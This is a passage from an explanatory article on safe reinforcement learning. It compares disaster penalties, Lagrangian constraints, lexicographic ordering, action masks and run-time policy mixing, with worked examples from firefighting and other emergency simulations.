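The method performed worse when hitting a hazard did not end the episode, a case its theory doesn't cover. Its agents were still safer than the baselines but had difficulty earning reward. In a simpler task with one large hazard, replacing up to half of the robot's actions with random ones had little effect on failures or returns.

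In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) simplify the method by setting the penalty to the difference between the agent's highest and lowest value estimates, which leaves the designer nothing extra to tune. But like an infinite penalty, the method aims for the lowest achievable probability of disaster no matter how much other reward the agent gives up, so it doesn't suit a brigade that would accept slightly more risk to save more people. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse, and suggest giving lesser harms a fraction of the full penalty.

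### When one number swamps the rest

In a large simulation, a neural network usually estimates the values, and training reduces its squared errors. If a disaster is worth −1,000, a 1 percent error in its estimated value is 10, or 100 when squared. Mistaking an action worth 0.8 for one worth 0.5 gives a squared error of only 0.09. Training therefore mostly corrects errors about disasters, and the network may hardly learn to tell good safe actions from mediocre ones.

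A large penalty also makes returns noisy. If 1 percent of episodes end in a disaster with a penalty of 100, the agent needs about 10,000 episodes to estimate its average return to within 0.1. With a penalty of 10,000, it needs about 100 million episodes.

A designer can recognise that a large penalty is disrupting training when returns drop sharply after every disaster and runs with different random seeds produce very different policies. The agent may avoid disaster reliably but choose almost arbitrarily among safe actions.

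Many training programs limit rewards to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable, but this would turn a penalty of 100 into a penalty of 1, even though the reward table would still list it as 100. Dividing every reward by 100 keeps the exchange rates but makes the differences between ordinary rewards tiny. It is safer to estimate the probability of disaster separately and multiply it by the penalty when comparing actions. The designer can also change the ordinary rewards so that a smaller penalty is enough.

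*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) measured the effect of penalty size while a backup controller protected the agent during training. When the agent proposed an action that was too dangerous, the backup took over, and the learning algorithm recorded a penalty and treated the episode as over. After training, the researchers tested the agent without the backup.

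One of their tasks used a half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that earns reward for speed and must keep one part of its body within a set range of heights. With both kinds of backup they tried, larger penalties helped the robot learn to be safe sooner and made it safer after training, but lowered its return. With a backup that planned 16 steps ahead, smaller penalties also led to more violations during training.

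The size of the penalty matters even when the best policy does not depend on it. If the agent always has some action that won't trigger the backup, the best policy under any penalty above 0 never triggers it. But a trained agent usually falls short of the best possible return by some amount ε. Wagener and colleagues proved that, with a penalty of P, removing the backup raises such an agent's probability of failure by at most ε/P. Each intervention lowers the return by at least P, so an agent with a small shortfall can trigger only a few. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 5 percentage points for P = 2 but 100 points for P = 0.1, which is no guarantee.

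However, a larger P can make learning noisier and so increase ε. Wagener and colleagues warn that very large penalties can destabilise training, and they preferred to improve the backup instead. With the planning backup, any nonzero penalty produced a safe robot. With a simpler backup that looked only one step ahead, the penalty had to be relatively large, probably because sometimes no action would have avoided an intervention.

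### Disasters too rare to learn from

In the original fire simulation, an agent that acts at random incapacitates the firefighter in about 2 percent of episodes from the standard start. An agent that has learned to contain the fire first, and acts at random on only one step in ten, does so about once in 61,000 episodes. The agent therefore experiences the penalized event less often as it improves.

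Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this can undermine safety. Many methods estimate how close each state is to a violation, for example by averaging γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. They prove an upper bound on this estimate's error, which loosens as N becomes larger and more variable. Under some further assumptions, a safer policy makes N more variable. The estimate can therefore become less accurate as the agent becomes safer, and the errors can lead it back into danger. A failure rate that falls and then rises again, or that stays above zero, would fit this pattern.

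They address this by training a second policy that seeks out violations while staying fairly close to the main policy. When more than 95 percent of recent states look safe, the second policy collects half of the data. The algorithm then reweights this data because the main policy would have met those situations less often. On a standard set of safety tasks, the method had the fewest violations of the methods tested, and its returns were close to the best.

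In a simulation, the designer can take the simpler option of choosing where episodes start. Some could begin with a moderately injured and unprepared firefighter in a Moderate fire, where one careless rescue ends in collapse.

The designer can also penalise the agent for coming close to disaster. In the main experiment, Hao trained the arm with slightly drifting pillars that had a radius of 3 cm, then tested it with thicker ones. One version of the reward had only a collision penalty. Another added a penalty that began 8 cm from a pillar and grew as the arm approached the pillar's surface, and a separate penalty for rising above the pillars' tops. In the table, "safe success" means reaching the goal without touching a pillar.

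| Reward | Average closest approach | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 4 cm | Safe success, 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 and proximity charge | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the collision penalty 50 times as large reduced collisions in the training set-up from 6.5 to 1.0 percent. A designer who raises that penalty probably wants the arm to keep well clear of the pillars, but the penalty applies only when the arm touches one. A near miss is penalized no more than a wide detour, and it is a shorter path. With the larger penalties, only 3 of 20 training runs produced an arm that was safe at least half the time around the thickest pillars, while all 30 runs with the proximity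 charge did.

The arm also stopped colliding sooner with the charge, within 15,000 training steps in the median run, compared with about 127,500 without it. However, the charge made the path about 19 percent longer, and by the end of training the arm reached the goal 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.0 percent without the charge. Hao points out that the charge is not the kind of shaping reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It is meant to change the agent's objective, so the designer has to want the extra distance for its own sake.

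### Raising the penalty gradually

A fixed penalty has to suit both the beginner and the finished agent. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) called it cumbersome to balance performance and safety with a single penalty weight. The designer can instead start training with a mild penalty and raise it in stages as the agent's skill improves. In the earlier rescue example, the beginner fails one time in five, so trying is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 4. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts will keep trying even at a penalty of 100. The ROSARL algorithm creates its own schedule because its penalty starts near 0 and grows with the value estimates.

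An agent learns bad habits as well as skills while the penalty is small, and raising the penalty too quickly can still make it stop acting. It makes sense to wait until the failure rate is below the indifference point for the next penalty, so that acting remains worthwhile after the increase.

The penalty in the last stage of training has to be the one the designer intends, because the agent ends up with that stage's trade-off between reward and risk. If the designer wants a penalty of 100 but stops at 10 because the training curves look good, the agent will accept a 9 percent risk of disaster for a gain of 1, when the designer meant to allow only about 1 percent.

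The agent also has to learn the final value after the designer sets it. Suppose its estimate for a fatal action is −10, the penalty rises to 100, and each new disaster moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards −100. The estimate would take 22 disasters to reach −91, or about 1.3 million episodes at one disaster per 61,000 episodes. Episodes stored from earlier stages slow learning further if they still contain the old penalty. The designer can avoid both problems by storing a record that a disaster happened and applying the current penalty whenever the agent learns from that episode again.

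Returns from different stages also can't be compared directly. A policy that saves four people with a 1 percent risk of collapse scores 3.9 when the penalty is 10 and 3.0 when it is 100, even though its behaviour is the same. To see whether the agent is improving, the designer should score every checkpoint with the final penalty and plot disasters separately from rewards.

Training under the final penalty also has to continue until the agent's behavior settles. *BXRL* (2026) tracked a simulated driver whose rewards stayed the same throughout. In the first million steps, the driver learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane, and by four million steps its survival score had risen from 0.04 to 0.85. After that it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the penalty for the collisions. A designer who stopped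 training at four million steps would have seen a cautious driver and concluded that the collision penalty was large enough.

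## Enforcing a limit outside the reward sum

A penalty for disaster counts towards the same total as every other reward, so an agent can still accept a higher risk of disaster in exchange for other rewards, as the simulated driver did when it began to speed. Designers can instead keep the limit out of that total by capping the expected number of disasters, ranking the objectives in a strict order, removing dangerous actions from the agent's choices, or correcting a trained agent's choices while it runs.

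### Capping the average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a separate column for costs. In the firefighter simulation, a step could cost 1 if it incapacitates the firefighter and 0 otherwise. The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J_r, among those whose expected total cost, J_c, is no more than a limit d:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

With this cost and no discounting, d = 0.02 allows at most 2 percent of episodes to end in incapacitation. Discounting the cost would weaken the limit. At γ = 0.7, a collapse on the eighth step would add only 0.082 to the total cost, so the same limit would allow the agent to collapse on that step in 24 percent of episodes.

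Many training methods combine the return and the limit in a *Lagrangian*, a score with an adjustable penalty λ called the *multiplier*:

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The agent trains for a while with λ fixed, as it would under an ordinary penalty. The algorithm then measures the average cost and updates the multiplier, using a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

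Suppose a quick plan returns 4 with a 10 percent risk of collapse, a careful plan returns 3 with a 1 percent risk, and the limit is 2 percent. The careful plan gives up 1 unit of return to reduce the risk by 0.09, so the agent prefers it once λ exceeds 1/0.09, or 11.1. With η = 50, training goes as follows:

| Update | λ before | Plan chosen | Risk minus limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Quick | +0.08 | 4 |
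| 2 | 4 | Quick | +0.08 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | Quick | +0.08 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | Careful | −0.01 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 11.5 | Careful | −0.01 | 11 |
| 6 | 11 | Quick | +0.08 | 15 |

The agent then repeats a cycle of eight updates on the careful plan and one on the quick plan. Its average risk over each cycle is (0.10 + 8 × 0.01)/9, which is exactly 2 percent. But at any moment the policy's risk is either 1 or 10 percent. If training stops just after a quick update, the designer gets an agent with five times the permitted risk.

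The best policy under this limit also mixes the plans, choosing the quick one at random in one incident out of nine, for a return of 3.11. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that constrained problems may need such random policies, whereas unconstrained problems never do. No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture, as in Massiani and colleagues' example of a 10 percent allowance.

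A fire brigade may not want a random draw to decide when its firefighters take a 10 percent risk. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* warns that randomized policies can be ethically questionable where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment. If the designer allows only policies that always make the same choice, the careful plan is the only one that meets the limit.

### Multipliers that overshoot

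The multiplier in the example swings because it responds only after the agent has changed its behaviour. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a further reason. While the policy stays the same, its average cost c is fixed, and the best multiplier λ minimises λ(d − c), where d is the limit. This λ is 0 if c is below d and the largest allowed value if c is above d, so an exact solution jumps between extremes even when the algorithm knows the cost perfectly. The paper adds a term that makes the multiplier rise smoothly as the cost goes over the limit.

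Other researchers borrow methods from control engineering, such as the PID controller, which also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that affect the cost, which reduced oscillation in simulated tests. These methods have their own settings. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that PID control often does no better than the plain update.

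If a multiplier never stops growing, the agent usually can't meet the limit. When Roy and colleagues required a simulated character never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing, the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. They fixed this by rescaling the weights on the reward and the constraints to always add up to 1.

A limit of d = 0 causes the same problem when every policy carries some risk. The average cost is always above the limit, so the update can only raise λ, and the agent ends up with something close to the infinite penalty the designer might have hoped to avoid.

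### Constraints against hand-tuned penalties

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues that constraints should be the standard way to specify safety. A designer who knows the acceptable level of harm can set it as a limit, but would have to train an agent first to work out the right penalty. The paper also argues that safety requirements often have a point beyond which reducing harm further makes no useful difference, and a limit can mark that point.

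"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. The paper tests PPO and TRPO, two standard training methods, with and without a Lagrange multiplier. It also tests CPO, which enforces the limit by solving a small constrained problem at each update. The table shows averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1.

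| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multipliers kept costs close to the limit but reduced the return by more than two thirds. With a four-legged robot, plain PPO learned to walk, but PPO with a multiplier earned nothing. None of the experiments included a fixed penalty, so although they support the claim that multipliers can enforce a limit, they don't show that penalties can't.

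Roy and colleagues tested fixed penalties. Their character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 percent of the time. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

| Requirements | Combinations of penalties tried | Good policies that met every requirement |
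|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

With multipliers, the designer entered the percentages directly, and the agent met each requirement when that was the only one. When given five requirements at once, the agent satisfied them all but never learned to reach the goal, like the agents that freeze under large penalties. It succeeded only after the researchers added a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes. A designer who uses limits may therefore need to set a minimum for task success as well as a maximum for harm.

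Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared the two approaches in deep learning more generally. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. None of 20 penalty sizes, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy was 84 percent with the multiplier and 74 percent with the penalty that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty between 1 and 2.15. They argue that a poor penalty changes the problem the agent is solving, whereas a poor step size makes training slow or unstable.

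Another argument for enforcing a limit outside the reward sum is accountability. If a designer raises a limit from 1 to 2 percent, anyone who reads the specification can see that the requirement is weaker. Lowering a penalty from 100 to 50 may weaken the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning.

Penalties also transfer poorly between tasks. For five simulated tasks, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest fixed penalty multiplier that still let the agent keep more than 75 percent of the return it earned without a penalty. The multiplier was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. In a simulated tutoring system, *MC-CPO* (2026) found that raising a penalty from 0.05 to 5 had no noticeable effect once the course had 25 concepts. The paper warns that when the reward for keeping students engaged outweighs the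 penalties, the best policy may still exploit that reward.

However, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports a case where a penalty did better than a multiplier method. In a small grid world, the agent had to explore as widely as possible within a safety limit. Once the penalty was large enough for the agent to meet the limit, increasing it by several orders of magnitude hardly reduced exploration. The multiplier method, though carefully tuned, kept oscillating around the limit.

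A designer can also penalise only the part of the average cost above the limit. In the example with two plans, a penalty proportional to this excess makes the one-in-nine mixture the best policy whenever the penalty rate is above 11.1, the multiplier at which the plans tie. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes an existing method with the same property, but notes that the method doesn't specify how large the penalty has to be. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the agent always goes slightly over the limit. With a coefficient of 1,000, its risk would be about 2.6 percent, and with 10,000 about 2.06 percent. As *CSPO* (2026) explains, smooth penalties like this typically match the constraint exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients make training noisier and the agent too cautious. These penalties depend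 on the average over many episodes, so the designer can't enter them in a reward table, which scores one step at a time.

Constraints don't help if the cost column is wrong. A cost of 1 for incapacitation does not limit lesser injuries, which the firefighter table also omits. Ray and colleagues accept that designers must still specify the costs, but expect a cost such as "do not strike a human" to carry over to new tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

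### Limits stricter than an average

Ray and colleagues set the limit d to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, where each unsafe step counted as 1. An agent could meet this average limit with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or with 39 safe episodes and one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe. Other kinds of limit distinguish between these two patterns.

| Agent | Average unsafe steps | Episodes with more than 100 | Average over the worst 5 percent of episodes |
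|---|---|---|---|
| 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 2.5% | 500 |

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad outcome, for example by requiring that at most 1 percent of episodes have more than 100 unsafe steps. A limit on the *conditional value at risk* caps the average over a fixed worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent. Either can rule out the second agent. If a disaster can happen only once per episode, the undiscounted average number of disasters per episode is already the probability of one, so a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on that average.

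Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) showed in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can limit the probability or severity of violations by changing the cost and keeping the multiplier. To limit probability, the designer sets the cost to 1 when a violation is large enough to matter and 0 otherwise. To limit severity, the designer sets it to the amount by which the agent exceeds a tolerance. Suppose buildings on a power network exceed the voltage limit by 0.1 units on average, with safe moments counted as zero. In the worst 5 percent of moments, they can then exceed it by at most 0.1/0.05 = 2 units on average. Because these guarantees use discounted averages, they mostly cover the near future.

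A limit can also apply to each run separately. The designer adds the remaining allowance to the state the agent observes. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a version in which the agent receives no penalty until a run exceeds its allowance, and is then penalised at once for the full amount used so far. This sudden jump is hard for a neural network to learn.

The strictest form requires safety in every state the agent reaches. Zhang and colleagues enforce this with a function F(x), the discounted number of future violations from state x. F(x) is 0 only if the agent never again breaks the limit, so they require F(x) = 0 for every possible starting state. Each state needs its own multiplier, which a neural network outputs.

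The network makes oscillation worse because a high penalty in a dangerous state can spread to safe states nearby, and the network can lose its learned penalty for a danger that the agent has stopped visiting. Zhang and colleagues add a second penalty that responds immediately to violations, and train the network towards calculated target values. In their experiments, this gave better safety and higher returns than existing methods. But their theory assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it doesn't cover a fire that can flare up at random.

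### Putting one objective first

A constrained problem may have no solution, whereas a lexicographic order always ranks the available policies. In its *thresholded* form, any return above a chosen level on the higher objective counts as equal to that level. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate each policy's return on the most important objective.
2. Replace any return above the threshold with the threshold.
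3. Keep the policies that now have the highest return.
4. Choose among them by the next objective.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, provide a suitable example. An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent has an individual reward for reaching its destination and an ethical reward that subtracts 1 for hitting someone and adds 1 for using the bin. Three policies are optimal for some weighting of the two:

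| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 |
| Regimented (obeys the rule against hitting) | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 |

A strict order with ethics first selects the ethical policy. With an ethics threshold of 0, the regimented and ethical policies count as equal on ethics, so the regimented one is selected for its higher individual return. A threshold of 0.2 selects the ethical policy again, while at −0.5 all three policies meet the threshold and the unethical one is selected because it has the highest individual return. The designer therefore has to decide how ethical a policy must be before the agent may pursue its own goal.

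Without a threshold, the lower objective hardly ever matters, because exact ties are rare. Estimation errors make this worse. If one policy's estimated ethical return is 0.240 and another's is 0.239, a strict order picks the first, however much better the second does on everything else.

Treating near-ties as ties creates a different problem because the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose policies A, B and C have ethical returns of 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08 and individual returns of 1, 2 and 3, and that ethical differences below 0.1 count as ties. B then beats A and C beats B on individual return, but A beats C on ethical return, so there is no best policy. A threshold avoids this cycle because every policy's ethical return is compared with the same fixed level.

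A threshold also avoids the extreme caution that an infinite penalty causes. A strict order that puts the firefighter first is just as cautious, since the agent would save nobody rather than four people if that cut the risk of collapse from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If the threshold allows a risk of up to 1 percent, both plans are acceptable and the agent saves the four people.

An agent that checks only its future risk at each step can exceed the threshold over a whole run. It can take a 0.9 percent risk, survive, and then take another. After ten such steps the total risk is about 8.6 percent, even though every check passed. The agent has to keep track of how much of the allowed risk it has already used.

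### A finite weight that puts ethics first

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed *ethical embedding* to get the result of a strict order while training with an ordinary single reward. The method finds a weight for the ethical reward large enough to make every optimal policy ethical. They define an ethical policy as one that never breaks a rule and earns as much praise as possible. Among the ethical policies, the agent should choose the one with the highest individual return.

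The algorithm first computes the *convex hull*, which consists of the policies that are best for at least one weighting. It then takes the two with the highest ethical returns and finds the weight at which the more ethical one becomes better. In the garbage example, these are the ethical and regimented policies, and the weight w has to satisfy

0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

so w must be greater than 0.84/0.12 = 7. Below 5.2 the unethical policy is best, and between 5.2 and 7 the regimented one is. The researchers set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, and after 5,000 iterations it had learned to take the garbage to the bin.

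Like the penalty needed to separate two levels of risk, this weight is the ratio of the individual return the agent must give up to the gap in ethical return. It is finite if the decision process is finite and at least one policy is fully ethical, but in a random world it may be too large to train with.

Vamplew and colleagues' objection that no scalar reward can represent a lexicographic order still holds, because the embedding only has to rank the best policy first. Adding a new option can change even which policy ranks first. At a weight of 7.1, a shortcut with an individual return of 1.5 and an ethical return of 0.2 would score 2.92, compared with 2.29 for the ethical policy. The designer would have to raise the weight above 22.75 for the ethical policy to score higher again. The guarantee therefore holds only in the environment for which the designer computed the weight, and only for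 an agent that finds the best policy, so the agent can still break the rules during training.

Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, applied the same process to a conversational agent that surveys people during a game. In tests with simulated users, the agent learned to ask questions respectfully while still trying to collect as much information as possible.

### Removing dangerous actions

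A *mask* stops the agent from choosing certain actions in certain states. If a policy would evacuate with probability 0.6, contain the fire with probability 0.3 and prepare equipment with probability 0.1, masking evacuation raises the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. A *shield* checks the action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is dangerous. Ray and colleagues also mention methods in which people override an agent's unsafe actions.

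The mask for the original firefighter simulation is the list of 60 forbidden state-action pairs. It prevents incapacitation from the first step of training, whatever the reward table contains. Ramirez and colleagues advise designers to enforce a requirement directly wherever the structure of the problem allows it.

Checking one step ahead is enough there because the simulation has no irrecoverable states. For a car that can go too fast to stop, the mask has to forbid the earlier decision to speed up. The designer can find such decisions by working backwards:

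1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every other state in which each available action leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.
4. Forbid every action that leads from an unmarked state to a marked one.

An agent that starts in an unmarked state then always has a permitted action and never reaches an unsafe state. This works only if the designer has correct rules for what each action does and the agent knows which state it is in.

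A mask can fail if it is built from the wrong rules. For example, a designer might build the mask from the original injury rules but use it in the harsher training version of the fire. From the standard start, the first unprepared rescue then lowers the firefighter's health by two levels instead of one. The mask correctly blocks another rescue while the fire is Moderate. But if the agent contains the fire once, the mask permits the next rescue, which incapacitates the firefighter, because a fire below Moderate is harmless under the original rules but not under the harsher ones.

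When outcomes are random, a mask usually has to allow some risk, and a limit of 0.1 percent per step allows a total of almost 5 percent over 50 steps.

For robots with continuous controls, some shields choose the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Ray and colleagues point out that this choice can depend heavily on how the designer describes the actions. For example, the nearest safe motor command may not produce the most similar movement.

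A masked agent never experiences the disasters that the mask prevents, so it may never learn to avoid them. If someone later removes the mask, the agent may choose a fatal action because it never tried that action in training. The designer has to keep the mask in place after training, or penalise attempts to take a forbidden action, as Wagener and colleagues did with their backup controller.

### Adjusting a policy while it runs

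Priorities can change after training. An operator can change an agent's behaviour without retraining it by mixing its policy with a second one that favours the new priority. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested this in a simulated computer network. They combined the two policies as

π(a) = (1 − α)π_RL(a) + απ_align(a)

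where π_RL is the trained policy, π_align favours the chosen priority, and α runs from 0 to 1.

The trained agent defended the network from an attacker. Its reward fell when the attacker took over ordinary machines or disrupted a key service, and when the agent restored a machine, which briefly takes it offline. The researchers left three servers that matter for confidentiality, integrity and availability out of the reward, and as they expected, the trained agent failed to protect them. To build the second policy, they scored every possible action by how much it would help with the chosen priority and gave higher-scoring actions a higher probability.

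They compared fixed mixtures with an adaptive rule that uses π_align only while a relevant server is under attack and π_RL the rest of the time. They also trained agents with *reward shaping*, here a bonus for each action that helped the priority. The alignment score below is the share of steps on which the agent took such an action.

| Method | Alignment score with 16 machines | As the network grows to 61 machines |
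|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 0 |
| Reward shaping | About 0.91 | Falls towards 0 |
| Fixed mixture, α = 1 | About 1.0 | Stays near 1.0 |
| Adaptive rule | About 0.52 | Stays near 0.52 |

On the small network, reward shaping arguably did best, because it often prevented the most damage to the servers and kept more of the original reward than the fixed mixture at α = 1. On the largest networks, the bonus barely changed the shaped agents' behaviour. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that helpful actions became too rare among the many available for the agent to learn from the bonus. The comparison also gives mixing an advantage, because π_align starts with a score for every action, while the shaped agent has to discover which actions earn the bonus.

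The adaptive rule protects the servers better than its low score suggests. It takes fewer helpful actions because it does little for the servers while nobody is attacking them, but on the small network it cut the loss of confidentiality about as much as a constant α of 1. However, the agent detects an attack on a server one step after it happens, so it can't stop the first successful attack. That delay may be tolerable for a server that the agent can restore, but a rule that responds only after a firefighter has collapsed would be useless.

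Mixing doesn't create a hard limit either. If the trained policy takes a forbidden action with probability 0.8 and α is 0.5, the mixture still takes it at least 40 percent of the time. Even at α = 1 the forbidden action can occur, because the formula for π_align gives every action a nonzero probability, so an operator who needs to rule an action out has to mask it.

### Choosing a method

Ramirez and colleagues recommend first deciding whether something is a preference or a requirement. Professionalism and proximity are preferences, so rewards and weights suit them. For a requirement such as avoiding incapacitation, the choice of method depends mainly on how well the designer can predict the results of actions and how much risk is acceptable.

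| Situation | Method | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The results of actions are known, and a safe course always exists | Mask or shield | The unsafe states and correct transition rules |
| The world is small enough to solve exactly, and one objective must come first | Ethical embedding | Separate rewards, and a new calculation whenever the world changes |
| Results are uncertain, and an average rate of harm is acceptable | Constrained process with a multiplier | A cost and a limit |
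| Results are uncertain, and one very bad episode is unacceptable | Limit on probability or on the worst cases | A definition of a bad episode, and enough episodes to measure rare ones |
| Nobody knows whether any policy can meet the desired limit | Thresholded lexicographic order | A ranking of the objectives and a threshold |
| Priorities will change after training | Mixing policies at run time | A score for how much each action helps each priority |

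Violations during training matter when the agent learns on real equipment or near people. A multiplier is then a poor choice on its own, because it usually starts at zero and rises only after the agent exceeds the limit. A mask works from the first step, provided the designer already knows which actions to forbid. In a simulation, the designer can allow violations during training and judge only the finished policy.

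These methods can also be combined. In a fire with random flare-ups, a mask could block rescues certain to incapacitate the firefighter, and a constraint could limit the remaining risk to a level agreed with the brigade. The reward table would then only need to determine how the agent balances professionalism and proximity within those limits.

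## Reward settings in other emergency simulations

Researchers have published reward settings for several other simulated emergencies. The five simulations below use rewards to train agents, and a sixth, RoboCup Rescue, scores the entries in a long-running competition. Most designers chose their numbers to test an algorithm or run a game. The exchange rates calculated here show how an agent that maximised those numbers would behave. They aren't evidence of what anyone thinks a life or a hospital is worth.

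### The published numbers

In *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, Peschl (2021) built the Burning Warehouse, a 6 × 6 grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner and six lost workers. The agent has 75 steps to pick up workers, use the extinguisher by standing at it, or do some of each.

*FireCommander* (Seraj, Wu and Gombolay, 2020) describes a game in which a team of drones fights fires that spread towards buildings. Some drones can only find fires and others can only put them out.

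*Firehose*, a 2022 MIT student project by Shen and Curtis, trained agents to contain a forest fire on a grid. The agent clears one square per step, which puts out any fire there and prevents the square from burning later.

cognac-marl's *Firefighting Graph*, part of a software package for training teams of agents, has a row of houses with one firefighter between each pair of neighbours. At each step, every firefighter goes to one of the two nearest houses.

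The Burning Forest is an example in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026). An agent crosses a forest to reach a goal and has to avoid burning squares.

| Simulation | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Burning Warehouse | 0.1 per step at the extinguisher, 1 per worker saved |
| FireCommander | −0.1 per step for each active fire. A fire on a site costs more per step: 5 at the drone depot or a power station, 2 at a hospital, 1 at a house, nothing extra on a road or lake |
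| Firehose | −10 times the share of the map that is on fire, at each step |
| Firefighting Graph | For each firefighter, minus the fire level of the house where the firefighter stands, at each step |
| Burning Forest | 10 for the goal, 1 for the first visit to a water source, 0 per road square, −0.1 per vegetation square, −1 for a burning square, which also ends the episode |

(The formula in the FireCommander guide adds the site penalty to the number of fires on sites. The text says that the penalty applies to each fire at each step, and the table follows the text.)

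### What offsets a life, a building or a patch of forest

In the Burning Warehouse, rescuing a worker earns a reward of 1, the same as ten steps at the extinguisher. On a grid this small, that is just enough to make every worker worth saving. No two squares are more than ten moves apart, and the agent can pick up a worker from an adjacent square, so one more rescue takes at most nine moves and a pick-up. An agent that makes this trip at the end of the episode gives up at most 1.0 in extinguisher reward and gains 1. On a 12 × 12 grid, the trip could take 22 steps and forfeit 2.2 in reward, so an agent with the same rewards would leave the worker behind.

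Peschl chose the reward of 1 per worker only as a convenient way to record an agent that saves people, and did not propose this rate as a fair one. A first agent trained on that reward alone, and an algorithm then inferred a reward from recordings of its behaviour. The final agent never received the 1 per worker, because Peschl assumed that designers can't easily write down the value of helping people.

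In FireCommander, the penalty per step is 0.1 for a fire in open country, 2.1 for one in a hospital and 5.1 for one at a power station. If a team had time to put out either one fire at the power station or two in the hospital, it would therefore incur a smaller penalty by saving the power station. If the choice were between one fire at the power station and three in the hospital, it would save the hospital.

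The drone depot has the same penalty as a power station, so it also outranks the hospital. This may be because the drones return there for power and water. Seraj and colleagues say that users can change the penalty values. The simulation has no patients or residents, so the hospital's penalty of 2 applies only to the building.

These penalties also apply at each step, so a small fire that burns for longer can add up to a larger penalty than a serious one that the drones put out immediately. For example, five steps of fire in a house add up to a penalty of 5.5, compared with 5.1 for one step at a power station.

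Firehose gives every burning square the same penalty, which depends on the size of the map. The penalty is 0.025 per step on a 20 × 20 map and a quarter of that on a 40 × 40 map. Shrinking every penalty by the same factor doesn't change the agent's choices on a given map. But if a designer added another reward, such as a fixed penalty for moving equipment, it would matter four times as much relative to a burning square on the larger map.

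### Penalties that look like limits

The Burning Forest comes closest to a hard constraint, because walking into a fire ends the episode. This works if the fires stay in place and the agent knows the map. An agent that burns loses the reward of 10 it could have earned at the goal, so the extra −1 hardly matters.
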